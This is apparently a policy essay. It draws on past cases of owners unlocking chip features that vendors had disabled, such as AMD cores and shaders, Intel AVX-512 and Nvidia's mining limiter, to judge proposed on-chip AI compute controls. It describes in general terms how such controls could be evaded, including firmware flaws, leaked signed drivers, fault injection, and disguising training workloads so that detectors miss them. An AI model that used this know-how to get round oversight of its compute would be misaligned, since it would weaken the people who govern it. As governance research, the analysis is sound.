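# What the history of unlocking vendor-disabled chip features predicts about on-chip AI controls

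## How chip makers lock features, and what on-chip AI controls would have to withstand

Chip makers routinely switch off parts of a processor that work, or could work, before selling it, and they may sell the same design as several models at different prices. Owners have often switched these features back on, whether to play games faster, earn more from mining cryptocurrency, or study how the lock worked, and some firms have made a business of it. Governments and policy researchers now want to put related locks into the chips that train and run AI models, so that an exported chip could prove which country it is in, or stop working without a valid permission. If owners have regularly restored what vendors switched off, what should a government expect from a similar lock?

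How strong a lock must be depends partly on its purpose. A chip maker that disables features on a cheaper model to protect sales of an expensive one loses little if one customer in a hundred unlocks them. An export control can fail if a single determined buyer unlocks ten thousand chips.

### Why makers switch off silicon that works

Many of the disabled parts of a chip are switched off because of manufacturing defects. A factory prints many copies of a design on one wafer. Flaws land more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to have one than a small chip. The maker tests each copy (each "die"), switches off the faulty blocks and sells the die as a lower grade. This sorting by quality is called binning. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) used for AI, has 128 processor blocks in the full design, but the first version shipped with 108 enabled. According to Tom's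 Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, the gap was due to the difficulty of making such a large chip, and Nvidia may have been saving its good dies for later products. Its successor, the H100, has 144 blocks on the full die and 132 in its main server version, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*.

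Binning also disables working silicon. Every unit of a model has to meet the same specification, so the maker sets the number of active blocks low enough for plenty of dies to reach it and disables the surplus blocks on better dies. An owner who turns a block back on therefore can't know in advance whether it works.

Chip makers also disable features that work, so that they can charge different buyers different prices. Tredennick (1991) complained in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that Intel was selling three parts built on essentially the same 486 die. The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, with its floating-point unit (the part that does fast arithmetic on fractions) disabled, cost $258. A buyer who later wanted that unit could add the 487SX upgrade for $799, bringing the total to $1,057. Economists call the cheaper version a damaged good. It lets the seller charge less to buyers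 who won't pay full price while still charging full price to those who will. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes the same method in air fares. Requiring a Saturday-night stay for a discount ticket deters business travellers, who would pay the most, because they want to be home for the weekend.

Chip makers also disable features to steer customers towards the product meant for them. Nvidia sells some GPUs for gaming and others for data centres, but some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and wired them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip companies might welcome on-chip monitoring because it would help them enforce each product's intended use.

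Export law gives chip makers an outside reason to lock features. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using performance thresholds to define the restricted items (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A maker that wants to keep selling there can do so by reducing an existing design's performance to below the thresholds. The vendor loses revenue if a price-tier lock is weak, whereas a weak export lock mainly harms the government that wrote the rule and may even make the product more attractive to buyers.

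### Where the lock sits

A maker can place the lock at several depths, and each step down takes some control away from the owner.

The shallowest place for a lock is the driver, the program on the owner's computer through which the operating system uses the chip. A driver lock checks the chip's model and withholds a feature from cheaper models, even though their hardware could provide it. The owner controls the computer, so they can alter the driver, replace it or keep an old version. The vendor can publish a corrected driver within days, but it only affects people who install it. The vendor has to rely on other pressure to update, such as new games and applications that need new drivers.

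Firmware is software stored on the device, beneath the operating system. Vendors seldom document it, so fewer people are able to change it. But if the chip runs whatever code it finds in that storage, whoever holds the device still controls the lock, and the vendor can respond only with an update that the holder may decline. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, notes that firmware is cheaper and more flexible than dedicated hardware, but that a state-level attacker will probably be able to extract it and search it for flaws, and that disguising the code doesn't guarantee protection.

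When a chip requires signed firmware, its owner can run only the versions that the vendor has signed. The vendor computes a cryptographic signature over the code with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key. At start-up the chip checks the signature and will not run code that fails, so changing even one byte stops the code from running. The boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, is fixed at manufacture. It verifies the next piece of code, which verifies the one after. The H100 already works this way, with keys fused into it at the factory.

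Such a chain can still fail if the checking code contains a mistake, if an attacker exploits a flaw in the signed code while it is running, or if the private key leaks. Whether the vendor can repair a flaw depends on where it is. If the flaw is in code that loads after the boot ROM, the vendor can sign a fixed version, but the chip must also record the oldest version it may accept. Otherwise the owner can reinstall the flawed version, whose signature is still valid. The vendor can correct a flaw in the boot ROM only in chips it has not yet made.

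Fuses, which work at a deeper level still, are microscopic conductors that the maker can burn through once. After testing a die, the maker burns a pattern into its fuses, and the chip reads that pattern each time it powers up. Nobody can unburn a fuse, including the vendor, so the vendor's mistakes are permanent too. But a fuse only records a setting. The block it refers to is still on the die, and the strength of the lock depends on what reads the fuse. If a circuit cuts the block off directly, an attacker has to interfere with the silicon or with the reading of the fuse. If the driver reads the fuse and then decides which features to offer, the lock is a driver lock, even though the fuse is permanent.

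The strongest way to withhold a feature is to leave its circuitry off the die. The owner then has nothing on the die to restore and can at most add or exchange parts around the chip, and the vendor has no lock to repair. But the maker must pay for a separate design and a separate set of manufacturing masks, and can no longer sell defective dies as the cheaper model, which is a main reason for offering one. That is why so many cheaper models use a lock instead.

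Attackers with the chip on a bench can also use fault injection against locks at any of these depths. They physically disturb the chip, for example through its power supply or with an electromagnetic pulse, so that it briefly malfunctions during a security check. The check can then give the wrong result even if the code has no mistakes and the signature scheme is sound. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Makes a Chip Tamper-Proof* lists skipped instructions, corrupted memory and reset lock bits among the effects of electromagnetic fault injection. A vendor may be able to reduce the weakness in later firmware by repeating the check, but it cannot add a sensor to detect the disturbance once the chip is sold.

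### One break for every chip, or one break per chip

The most important distinction among breaks is between a per-chip break, where somebody has to repeat the physical work on each chip, and what security engineers call a class break, which, once found, works on every item of the type with little extra work. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the difference with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock opens one door, and the next door is a new job. A flaw in the design of an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same.

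Rohlf applies the distinction to AI chips. If every chip had the same programming error that let an attacker run code of their choice, defeating the control would be very cheap. If each chip instead had its own key, derived from tiny physical variations in its manufacture, an attacker would have to extract the keys one at a time. Rohlf's design goal is therefore to make the attacker's cost rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

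Software attacks tend to be class breaks and physical attacks tend to be per-chip breaks, but there are exceptions. Ansari argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for them. This holds when each chip has its own secret, but not when chips share one. Under the EU's rules for testing smartcards, published by its cybersecurity agency ENISA as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), if an attacker extracts a master key common to all devices from one of them, repeating the attack on the others counts as requiring no further effort. A single physical attack can therefore produce a class break. So can using a physical method once to copy out hidden firmware, if the attacker then finds an ordinary software flaw in it.

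### What an AI control would face

An on-chip AI control is a mechanism in an AI chip that reports or limits the chip's use. Much of the literature calls it a hardware-enabled mechanism. Proposals cover four functions. Location verification checks which country a chip is in, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known locations. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip stops or slows down without a valid one. Metering counts the computation a chip performs, and an off-switch disables the chip. Most of these controls exist only as designs, which rely on security features that current chips have.

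The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the case for on-chip controls in its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Smugglers were already moving AI chips past US export rules, and broad rules hurt American firms and irritated allies. A CNAS working paper from the end of that year, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, again found the export controls hard to target well. In principle, a control inside the chip would let a government restrict particular users rather than whole countries.

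*Secure, Governable Chips* is frank about the weak point. Commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. Chip security has mostly protected the user of a machine from outsiders, or one cloud customer from another. In an AI control the owner of the chip may be the attacker. How much protection is enough then depends on the owner, and the report distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues reproduce:

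- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who knows.

Ansari instead sorts attackers by identity into commercial firms, which would mostly look for logical flaws in firmware or licence checks; well-resourced non-state groups, which could realistically use side-channel and voltage attacks on selected chips; and states with their own failure-analysis laboratories. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of small off-switches across a chip, starts from the fact that chips often end up in places with limited oversight, where they are exposed to theft and unauthorised use. The CNAS scheme has an advantage over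 sorting by identity because it separates an attacker's budget from their fear of exposure, and that fear determines whether inspections are useful.

Most of the people who have unlocked consumer chips fit none of the three settings. They spent little, like the minimal adversary, but many published their work under their own names, like the open adversary. Their successes show that some locks can be broken on a modest budget, but a lock they failed to break may have survived only because nobody with money wanted it open.

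Some hardware has resisted funded attackers. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the IBM 4758, a module that banks used in the early 2000s to guard the keys behind customers' PINs. Cutting through the sensing membrane around its electronics would have erased the keys. Anderson and his students worked on the device from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack the hardware. Instead, they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. The 4758 was also easier to enclose than an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat through its enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues expect that adapting secure enclosures to such chips may take substantial work.

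### Five measures for comparing cases

Past locks differ widely, including in the products they were used in and the motives of the people who broke them. They can still be compared on five measures, each relevant to AI controls.

Time from sale to first break runs from the day customers could buy the product to the first public demonstration that the lock had failed. It should be compared with how long the chip stays useful. In an example from ENISA's rules, an attack that takes a week is useless if a smartcard holds only its own key and the operator cancels lost cards within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. Erik Poll, a security lecturer, asks in his slides whether the attacker's effort is greater than the possible gain. For AI accelerators, O'Gara and colleagues assume a life of about three years, or a new generation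 every two. The measure can mislead, because someone may have broken a lock privately long before anyone announced it, and a lock with no recorded break may never have had a serious attacker. In *Attacking smartcards*, Poll separates hobbyists, who want fame, from professionals, who want money, and the professionals have every reason to keep quiet.

The effort of finding a break includes only the work up to the first success. ENISA's testers call this phase identification and rate it by elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, equipment and access to specimens. Accounts of unlocked chips rarely include money figures, so team size and type of equipment often have to serve as substitutes. Old cases may also overstate what the same work would cost now. In 1991 IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson's chapter calls this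 scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders can now rent the equipment that once distinguished funded organisations.

The cost of attacking each further chip belongs to the phase ENISA calls exploitation, in which a different attacker repeats the attack on another device by following a script from the first. The EU scheme adds the scores for finding and exploiting an attack into one, which suits a certificate. For AI chips it is better to keep them separate, because a buyer of ten thousand chips can spread the cost of finding an attack across all of them but must pay to repeat it on each one. Even so, an attack that must be repeated on every chip can still be practical. If it took a technician one day per chip, ten thousand chips would occupy about forty technicians for a year, a tolerable expense on hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Ansari's argument about scale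 is strong for attacks that tie up a specialised laboratory for each chip, and much weaker for a quick step that a workshop can learn.

The fourth measure is whether the vendor could repair the lock, and if so, whether the repair reached chips already sold or only later ones. AI controls might do better here than consumer products have. The architecture that CNAS sketches includes a security module that would stop a chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date, so an owner could not keep using an old, vulnerable version as a gamer can. Rohlf doubts that patching will be so straightforward when an adversary has the chip. That doubt seems justified particularly for flaws in the security module itself, because the module can compel updates only while it is intact.

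The last question is whether an inspector could tell that someone had tampered with a chip. O'Gara and colleagues call protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can interfere with the chip, and tamper-resistant if some attackers can't afford to. A tamper-evident chip can be opened, but an inspector will notice quickly and cheaply. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to the intrusion, for instance by deleting its keys. CNAS proposes starting with tamper evidence, which could suffice wherever occasional physical inspection is possible, and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations. Ansari treats tamper evidence as the right standard in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to ensure that any diversion of nuclear material is detected rather than to make it impossible. The supporting record is thin. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*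 (2024) notes that established methods rely on special packaging that nobody can remove without visible damage, and that evidence of practical success with tamper-proofing has been limited.

Tamper evidence also deters only attackers who mind being discovered, so it does not deter openly adversarial ones. An attacker who gets in through a firmware flaw need not touch the packaging, so an inspector could not rule out such an attack by finding the seal unbroken. The inspector would have to rely on attestation, the chip's own signed statement of what it is running, which can be trusted only if the signing key is secure.

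## Processor cores and instructions switched off after manufacture

Three times between 2009 and 2022, a large chip maker used firmware to keep part of a processor switched off, and customers switched it back on. AMD locked spare cores on its Phenom II processors and arithmetic units on several Radeon graphics cards, and Intel locked a set of instructions on its Alder Lake processors. Both companies then moved the lock on later chips into the silicon, or at least out of owners' reach, so the cases allow a fairly direct comparison of firmware locks with deeper ones on similar products.

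### Phenom II cores and the motherboard makers

A core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself. AMD's first Phenom II processors shared one design with four cores and 6 MB of cache, which is fast memory on the chip. To make cheaper models, AMD disabled one core (the X3 series), two cores (the X2) or a third of the cache (the X4 800 series).

The X3 went on sale on 9 February 2009. TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* (2009) reported that a Korean enthusiast had recovered the fourth core within two weeks. Motherboard makers repeated the result within a day, according to TechPowerUp's *Motherboard Vendors Confirm Phenom II X3 Core Unlock, Luck Needed* (2009).

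Owners could switch AMD's disabled cores back on through Advanced Clock Calibration, a feature AMD itself had added to the support chips on its motherboards to help run processors above their rated speed. As bit-tech's *How AMD Core Unlocking Works* explains, the feature also accepted codes specific to each processor model. AMD gave board makers these codes, and the right one switched on the hidden cores. At first, even the firms selling the feature could not explain how it unlocked cores. Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II* reported a theory that it loosened the processor's error checking. On either account, the disabled cores were still connected, so an instruction from the motherboard could switch them back on.

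Within a month the board maker ASRock was advertising the unlock as a reason to buy its boards (Hardwidge, *ASRock unlocks extra cache and cores on Phenom II*, 2009). The unlock attracted buyers because it could turn a $135 X3 720 into the equivalent of a $190 four-core X4 920.

Unlocking often failed or left the chip unstable. ASRock gave Tom's Hardware test data that split about evenly between chips that unlocked and ran stably, chips that unlocked but were unstable, and chips that did not unlock. Tom's Hardware then tested six processors. All three X4 810s regained their missing cache, but only one of three X3 720s regained its fourth core, and ASRock had supplied that one as a chip known to work. It locked up within minutes under a stress test and needed adjustment before it ran for an hour without error. One of the failed chips came from the same production week and revision, so a buyer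 could not pick a good chip by its date. The odds were similar on a later model, the X4 960T, which AMD made by disabling two cores of a six-core design. Angelini reports in *Meet Zosma* that ASRock got all six cores working on six of 16 samples.

Some board makers told journalists that unlocking was safe. Tom's Hardware's *Unlocking AMD CPU Cores Safe Say Mobo Makers* describes the disabled cores as having failed factory tests, which was true of some chips but probably not all. Shimpi (2010), in *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555*, explains that as manufacturing improved, AMD had too few faulty dies to meet demand for the cheap models and probably had to disable good cores as well. Newer chips were therefore more likely to have working disabled cores. With all four cores unlocked, Shimpi's own $99 X2 ran the first pass of a video-encoding test about 56% faster, close to the speed of AMD's best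 four-core model, but its highest clock speed without extra voltage fell from 3.8 to 3.6 GHz.

AMD told Tom's Hardware that the publicity was helping X3 sales and that it had no plans to stop enthusiasts from unlocking cores, but one board maker said AMD was pressing it to issue an update. The update contained new microcode, low-level code that the processor loads at start-up, and it ended unlocking on the Asus and Gigabyte boards that Tom's Hardware tried. It also fixed a fault that caused random reboots, which gave board makers a reason to adopt it. ASRock was in no hurry to update and said that if it had to, it would offer the old version alongside the new. In July, TechPowerUp's *Latest 785G Motherboards Continue to Support Core Unlocking* (2009) found that boards on AMD's newest platform still allowed unlocking.

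In 2010 AMD removed the core-unlocking function from its next generation of support chips. Board makers told bit-tech that AMD feared for its reputation, because buyers and PC assemblers were unlocking processors and then blaming AMD for unstable machines (*AMD removed core unlocking fearing for reputation*, 2010). According to the same article, Asus fitted a substitute circuit that cost a few dollars per board, Gigabyte added its own chip, and MSI restored the function through a firmware update that also covered boards it had already sold. Asus then marketed a tool that scanned the processor to determine which cores it could turn on (HotHardware, *ASUS Announces Exclusive CPU Core Unlocking Technology*).

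These firms gained sales from the unlock and lost nothing when AMD sold a cheaper processor. AMD asked them to enforce the lock against their own interest, and several declined for more than a year. An on-chip AI control could have the same problem if it depended on server makers to install the vendor's firmware updates.

### Radeon cards that turned into the dearer model

Graphics processors contain many small arithmetic units called shaders. In December 2010 AMD released the Radeon HD 6970 and the HD 6950, which used the same die, but AMD had turned off some of the HD 6950's shaders. TechSpot's *Radeon HD 6950 can be hacked into a 6970 with BIOS flash* gives their prices as $370 and $300. Within a couple of weeks, owners were converting the cheaper card by loading the HD 6970's firmware onto it.

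AMD could limit the number of shaders either by burning fuses in the chip or its mounting or by writing the limit into the card's firmware, according to W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*. Production cards normally used fuses, and AMD mostly kept the firmware method for engineering samples and review units. But the first HD 6950s on sale apparently all had the firmware limit. Replacing the firmware restored all 1,536 shaders, and the card performed as well as an HD 6970 once its clock speeds were raised to match.

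By late March 2011 W1zzard had collected reports on 696 cards. Of these, 672 (97%) worked fully after the change, 23 showed errors in the picture, and one did not unlock. Owners reported their own results, and those who succeeded may have been more likely to report, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower. It was still well above the rate for Phenom II cores, probably because AMD was limiting many fully working dies to supply the cheaper model. The benefit may have been smaller than it looked, though. Legit Reviews' *Unlocking The AMD Radeon HD 6950 to 6970* found that the extra shaders alone added almost nothing in some tests, and that most of the improvement came from converting the card completely.

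The card maker MSI also helped, by writing and publishing firmware that unlocked its version of the HD 6950, as Mannick (2011) reports in *MSI R6950 Twin Frozr III Power Edition Unlocking*. By then many owners were reporting that their attempts to unlock cards had failed. Mannick suspected that AMD had begun to cut the connections to the surplus shaders with a laser, and a later forum thread, *6950 laser cut shader unlock*, treats this as established. AMD does not seem to have confirmed it, but a change in production would explain why the same method stopped working on newer cards.

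The same weakness returned in 2013 on the Radeon R9 290, which had 2,560 shaders against 2,816 on the R9 290X. AMD was supposed to disable the extra shaders with a laser, but on some batches only firmware disabled them (PC Perspective's *So Apparently Some R9 290 Cards Can Flash In to a 290X* (2013)). Wccftech relays an explanation from Videocardz that the card maker TUL did not receive enough cut-down chips in time, so it used full ones and loaded them with the cheaper card's firmware. Whether a card could be unlocked therefore depended heavily on its brand. One PC Perspective reader, following an owners' survey, put the success rate at about 20% for XFX cards, 70 to 90% for three other brands, and zero for the rest.

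Overclockers UK, a British retailer, spared its customers the risk of a failed conversion by converting a whole batch of cards in advance and selling them at the lower price with a two-year warranty. A large buyer could pay for the same service. A success rate that would deter someone with one card matters much less to a firm that can test hundreds and resell the failures.

The supply of R9 290 cards that could be unlocked soon ran out. Mujtaba's *New Radeon R9 290 Cards Can Not be Unlocked To R9 290X* cites an Ocaholic investigation that found only chips made before the 38th week of the year could be converted. That week fell in September, and the reports of unlocking came in November, so AMD had probably switched to the hardware lock before anyone exposed the firmware one. In 2015 a developer published software that could tell which units on several Radeon models had a hardware lock and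 which had only a firmware lock (bit-tech's *Dev releases Radeon R9 Fury CU unlock tool* (2015)). Owners could recover only the units with a firmware lock, and TechPowerUp attributed the limited success of unlocking to AMD's probable use of both methods.

### AVX-512 on Alder Lake

Intel's case involved AVX-512, a feature of working cores. These instructions process 512 bits of data at once, which speeds up some scientific, encryption and video work. Intel's Alder Lake processors, released in November 2021, combined large performance cores with small efficiency cores, and only the large cores had AVX-512 circuitry. A program that used the instructions could therefore fail if the operating system moved it to a small core, and Intel dropped the feature a few months before launch.

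Intel told reviewers that it would fuse off the AVX-512 instructions in its 12th-generation Core processors, but it had not done so on the chips that went on sale (Cutress and Frumusanu 2021, *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*). Many early motherboards shipped with microcode that left the instructions available if users turned off the efficiency cores. Intel then issued microcode that was supposed to disable AVX-512 permanently, but MSI restored it, according to *MSI Re-Enables AVX-512 Support on Alder Lake CPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

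None of the published accounts gives a success rate, but there was less reason to expect faulty parts because Intel had disabled AVX-512 for compatibility, not because of defects. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs* notes that the German site Igor's Lab found the restored instructions used power more efficiently than the older ones they replaced. The main drawback was losing the efficiency cores, which made up half or more of the cores on some models.

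In this respect, AVX-512 is the closest of the three cases to an on-chip AI control. Phenom II owners who unlocked a disabled part risked finding it defective, but someone who removed a location check or licence requirement from an AI chip would have a processor that the manufacturer had already tested and sold as working.

In early March 2022, about four months after Alder Lake launched, Intel confirmed that it would fuse AVX-512 off in future Alder Lake chips. A source had told Tom's Hardware that newer batches of some models already lacked it (Tom's Hardware's *Intel Nukes Alder Lake's AVX-512 Support, Now Fuses It Off in Silicon*). Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* states that AVX-512 is fused off in all the laptop chips and most of the desktop ones. HotHardware's *Intel Starts Fusing Off AVX-512 In Alder Lake Silicon* thought Intel gained little from the change,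 though it left buyers who wanted the instructions with Intel's more expensive Xeon processors.

The fuses did not affect chips that customers already owned. TechPowerUp's *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022) suggested that these might become collectors' items. Intel could still change them through microcode, which the operating system can also load. In a bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug-tracking site, a commenter linked the disappearance of AVX-512 under Linux to Intel's May 2022 microcode update and noted that the release notes did not mention it. Owners could avoid the change by keeping the older microcode.

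Intel had also described a hardware lock that the product lacked. A government that required fused controls on AI chips would need to test production samples, because a maker can announce a fuse and then ship chips without burning it.

### Whether the hardware locks have held

AMD followed the Phenom II with the FX series in 2011. All seven models used the same silicon, some with parts disabled, and AMD said it had closed off the route to unlocking them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Bulldozer Review* (2011) treats this claim with caution because AMD had said the same before the Phenom II. The claim seems to have held for the FX series, though the evidence is thin. In a 2012 forum thread, *Unlock FX-6100 disabled modules (disabled cores)*, taseas describes a failed attempt on an ASRock board with an unlocking feature and mentions one success that nobody confirmed.

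On two generations of AMD's Radeon graphics cards, replacing the firmware got around the limits AMD had set in firmware but not those it had set in silicon. In 2019, owners of the RX 5700 could load the firmware of the more expensive RX 5700 XT and raise the power limit from 150 to 180 watts, but TechPowerUp's *Flashing Radeon RX 5700 with RX 5700 XT BIOS* states that unlocking the shaders was impossible on that generation. In 2025, according to HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 With XT BIOS Mod Enables Faster Clocks*, new firmware raised the RX 9070's power limit from 220 to 304 watts and brought the card close to the speed of the more expensive model, but eight of its compute units, the blocks into which AMD groups its shaders, stayed off.

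No one appears to have publicly restored AVX-512 on a fused Alder Lake chip. Any return of 512-bit instructions to Intel's consumer processors will be a deliberate choice by Intel. KitGuru's *AVX-512 support is reportedly coming to "future Intel Core" processors* describes support for them in an Intel software library. But demand for the feature on Alder Lake was modest, so people may not have tried hard to defeat the fuses, and fuses did not stop a cryptocurrency-mining card from being converted into a data-centre accelerator.

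AMD has not always used the stronger lock since then. The BC-250, a mining board that ASRock sold, has a processor closely related to the one in Sony's PlayStation 5, with 24 of its 40 compute units enabled. Hackaday's *Re-enable All Compute Units on the PS5-Like BC-250 Cryptomining Card* (2026) reports that in 2026 a developer found that no fuse enforced the limit and restored all 40 by changing the driver. Many of these processors had probably failed Sony's quality checks, so some of the extra units may be faulty. The full set also draws more power, and Tom's Hardware's *ASRock BC-250 used for Steam Machine duty gains third-party hack* warns that at the higher speeds many owners use, the heat overwhelms the board's cooling.

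## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

AMD and Intel had disabled parts of their processors for all uses. In 2021 Nvidia instead sold gaming cards with all their advertised parts working and slowed them only when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Such a limiter has to recognise what the chip is doing. Several proposed AI controls would need the same ability, because they would permit some kinds of AI work and restrict others.

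Ethereum at that time paid people for computation. Miners used GPUs to compete to solve a puzzle by trying millions of guesses, called hashes, every second. On average, a miner's income rose in proportion to that speed, usually measured in megahashes (millions of hashes) per second, or MH/s. Gamers were struggling to find graphics cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021), the consulting firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators took a quarter of the cards shipped in that quarter, at a cost of about $500 million.

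### The RTX 3060 and a driver released by mistake

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 was due on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by around 50% (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia did not publish the attributes, but the algorithm is easy to tell from a game because it makes the GPU read repeatedly from scattered positions in a table several gigabytes long for as long as the miner leaves it running. For miners, Nvidia launched a separate line of cards without display outputs.

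The limiter was in the driver, but Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users removing the limit (PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The card accepted only firmware and drivers that carried Nvidia's signature, so owners could not simply edit the driver. They also could not go back to an older version, as some Alder Lake owners did to keep AVX-512, because every driver released for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit.

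This protection lasted less than three weeks. In March Nvidia posted a new driver for software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme, and two German websites found that RTX 3060 cards mined at full speed with it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, explaining that it included code meant for internal development. The withdrawal achieved little, as Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Many people already had copies, and the cards would accept the driver indefinitely because its signature was genuine and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because a second check still worked. That check depended on the width of the card's connection to the motherboard, which is often narrow in machines that hold many mining cards.

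A signature shows who issued a piece of code, but not whether they meant to release it. Any vendor that locks a chip is likely to keep internal versions of the code without the lock, because its engineers have to test the chip at full speed, and one leaked copy can unlock every chip that accepts the signature. Nvidia had just publicly promised that users could not remove the limit when it signed a driver that removed it, worked on customers' cards and had no expiry date. An expiry date would have limited the harm. A vendor could also tie each internal version to the serial numbers of its own test chips, or make chips accept only current versions, as in the CNAS design.

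### How miners recovered the lost speed

In late May 2021 Nvidia began shipping newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards with the limiter. These models had first gone on sale without it, so card makers put a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label on the new boxes and in shop listings (Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). The RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti had the revised limiter from the start, and so did new batches of the RTX 3060. Cards already sold kept their full mining speed, so miners could still buy them second-hand. An AI control introduced now would similarly leave older chips without it.

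The revised limiter held for about three months. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner let limited cards mine at up to 70% of full speed. According to Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, an RTX 3060 Ti that had mined at about 60 MH/s before the limiter and half that with it could now reach about 41 MH/s. The program worked on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers, so miners did not need a leaked driver or altered firmware. NBMiner's developer advised users to stay at 68% for stability, which suggests the program kept its activity just below the level that triggered the limiter.

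Other miners used the capacity that the limiter left idle to mine a second currency at the same time. By March 2022 sellers on Goofish, a Chinese marketplace for used goods, were offering custom cards that avoided the limiter by using a mobile processor (ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*). Demand for an unlocking tool also attracted fraud, and a program advertised in early 2022 as unlocking full speed turned out to be malware.

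The real full unlock came in early May 2022 from NiceHash, a mining software company. Its program raised the RTX 3080 Ti from the 85–88 MH/s miners were already getting to 117 MH/s, an increase of about a third, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The first release ran only on Windows and only for Ethereum's algorithm, and a couple of RTX 3060 owners reported no improvement. NiceHash did not disclose its method, presumably to make a fix harder, and a competitor, Kryptex, soon announced a similar unlock (Mann (2022), in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*). Nvidia had by then put a third version of the limiter on two cards launched in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB RTX 3080. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports that NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed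 shortly afterwards.

This was a class break, and because the program left the card itself unaltered, an inspector would have found nothing afterwards.

But the recovered speed was not worth much by then. Cibean estimated in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that most cards would need close to a year of mining to pay for themselves. An RTX 3060, listed at $329, would have made about 90 cents a day if it earned back its price in 365 days. NiceHash gave its full speed as about 50 MH/s, so each MH/s was worth about 1.8 cents a day. The full unlock added about 30 MH/s to an RTX 3080 Ti, worth about 54 cents a day, or roughly $16 a month.

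Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, about 130 days after the unlock, so a miner who installed the program at once would have gained about $70 per RTX 3080 Ti. This estimate is rough because many miners had paid more than the list price, which implies higher daily earnings if they expected to break even in a year, and because Ethereum's price fell sharply in June, which would have reduced earnings. A firm with a thousand such cards might have gained about $70,000 by installing the program.

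### Making forbidden work look permitted

Nvidia controlled the detector, and signature checks protected the driver from alteration. But miners still chose which program to run, and could keep rewriting it until it no longer triggered the limiter.

Two features of the design probably helped developers disguise mining. The limiter slowed the card as soon as it recognised mining, so they could tell within seconds whether a disguise had worked. Nvidia also had to avoid slowing games, which would have harmed the gamers the limiter was meant to help, so it would have had reason to leave ambiguous activity alone.

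Controls on AI would face a related problem. Some proposals would restrict training a model but not using the finished model, which is called inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposed regulations implicitly assume that training can be reliably detected. The researchers collected readings from GPUs running 93 training workloads, 59 of which they disguised as inference or as work unrelated to AI. The paper also describes an earlier system, WAVE, which identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. Its measurements had an overhead of at least 1,200%, so a job would take at least 13 times as long, which no operator would accept during normal use.

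*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested measurement from outside the chip. The researchers used a coil that senses electric current to make 930 five-second recordings of GPUs running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was especially recognisable from the step that updates the model's parameters. The researchers then recorded 680 more samples while trying four ways a dishonest operator might disguise training as inference, but they do not present these attacks as a comprehensive test.

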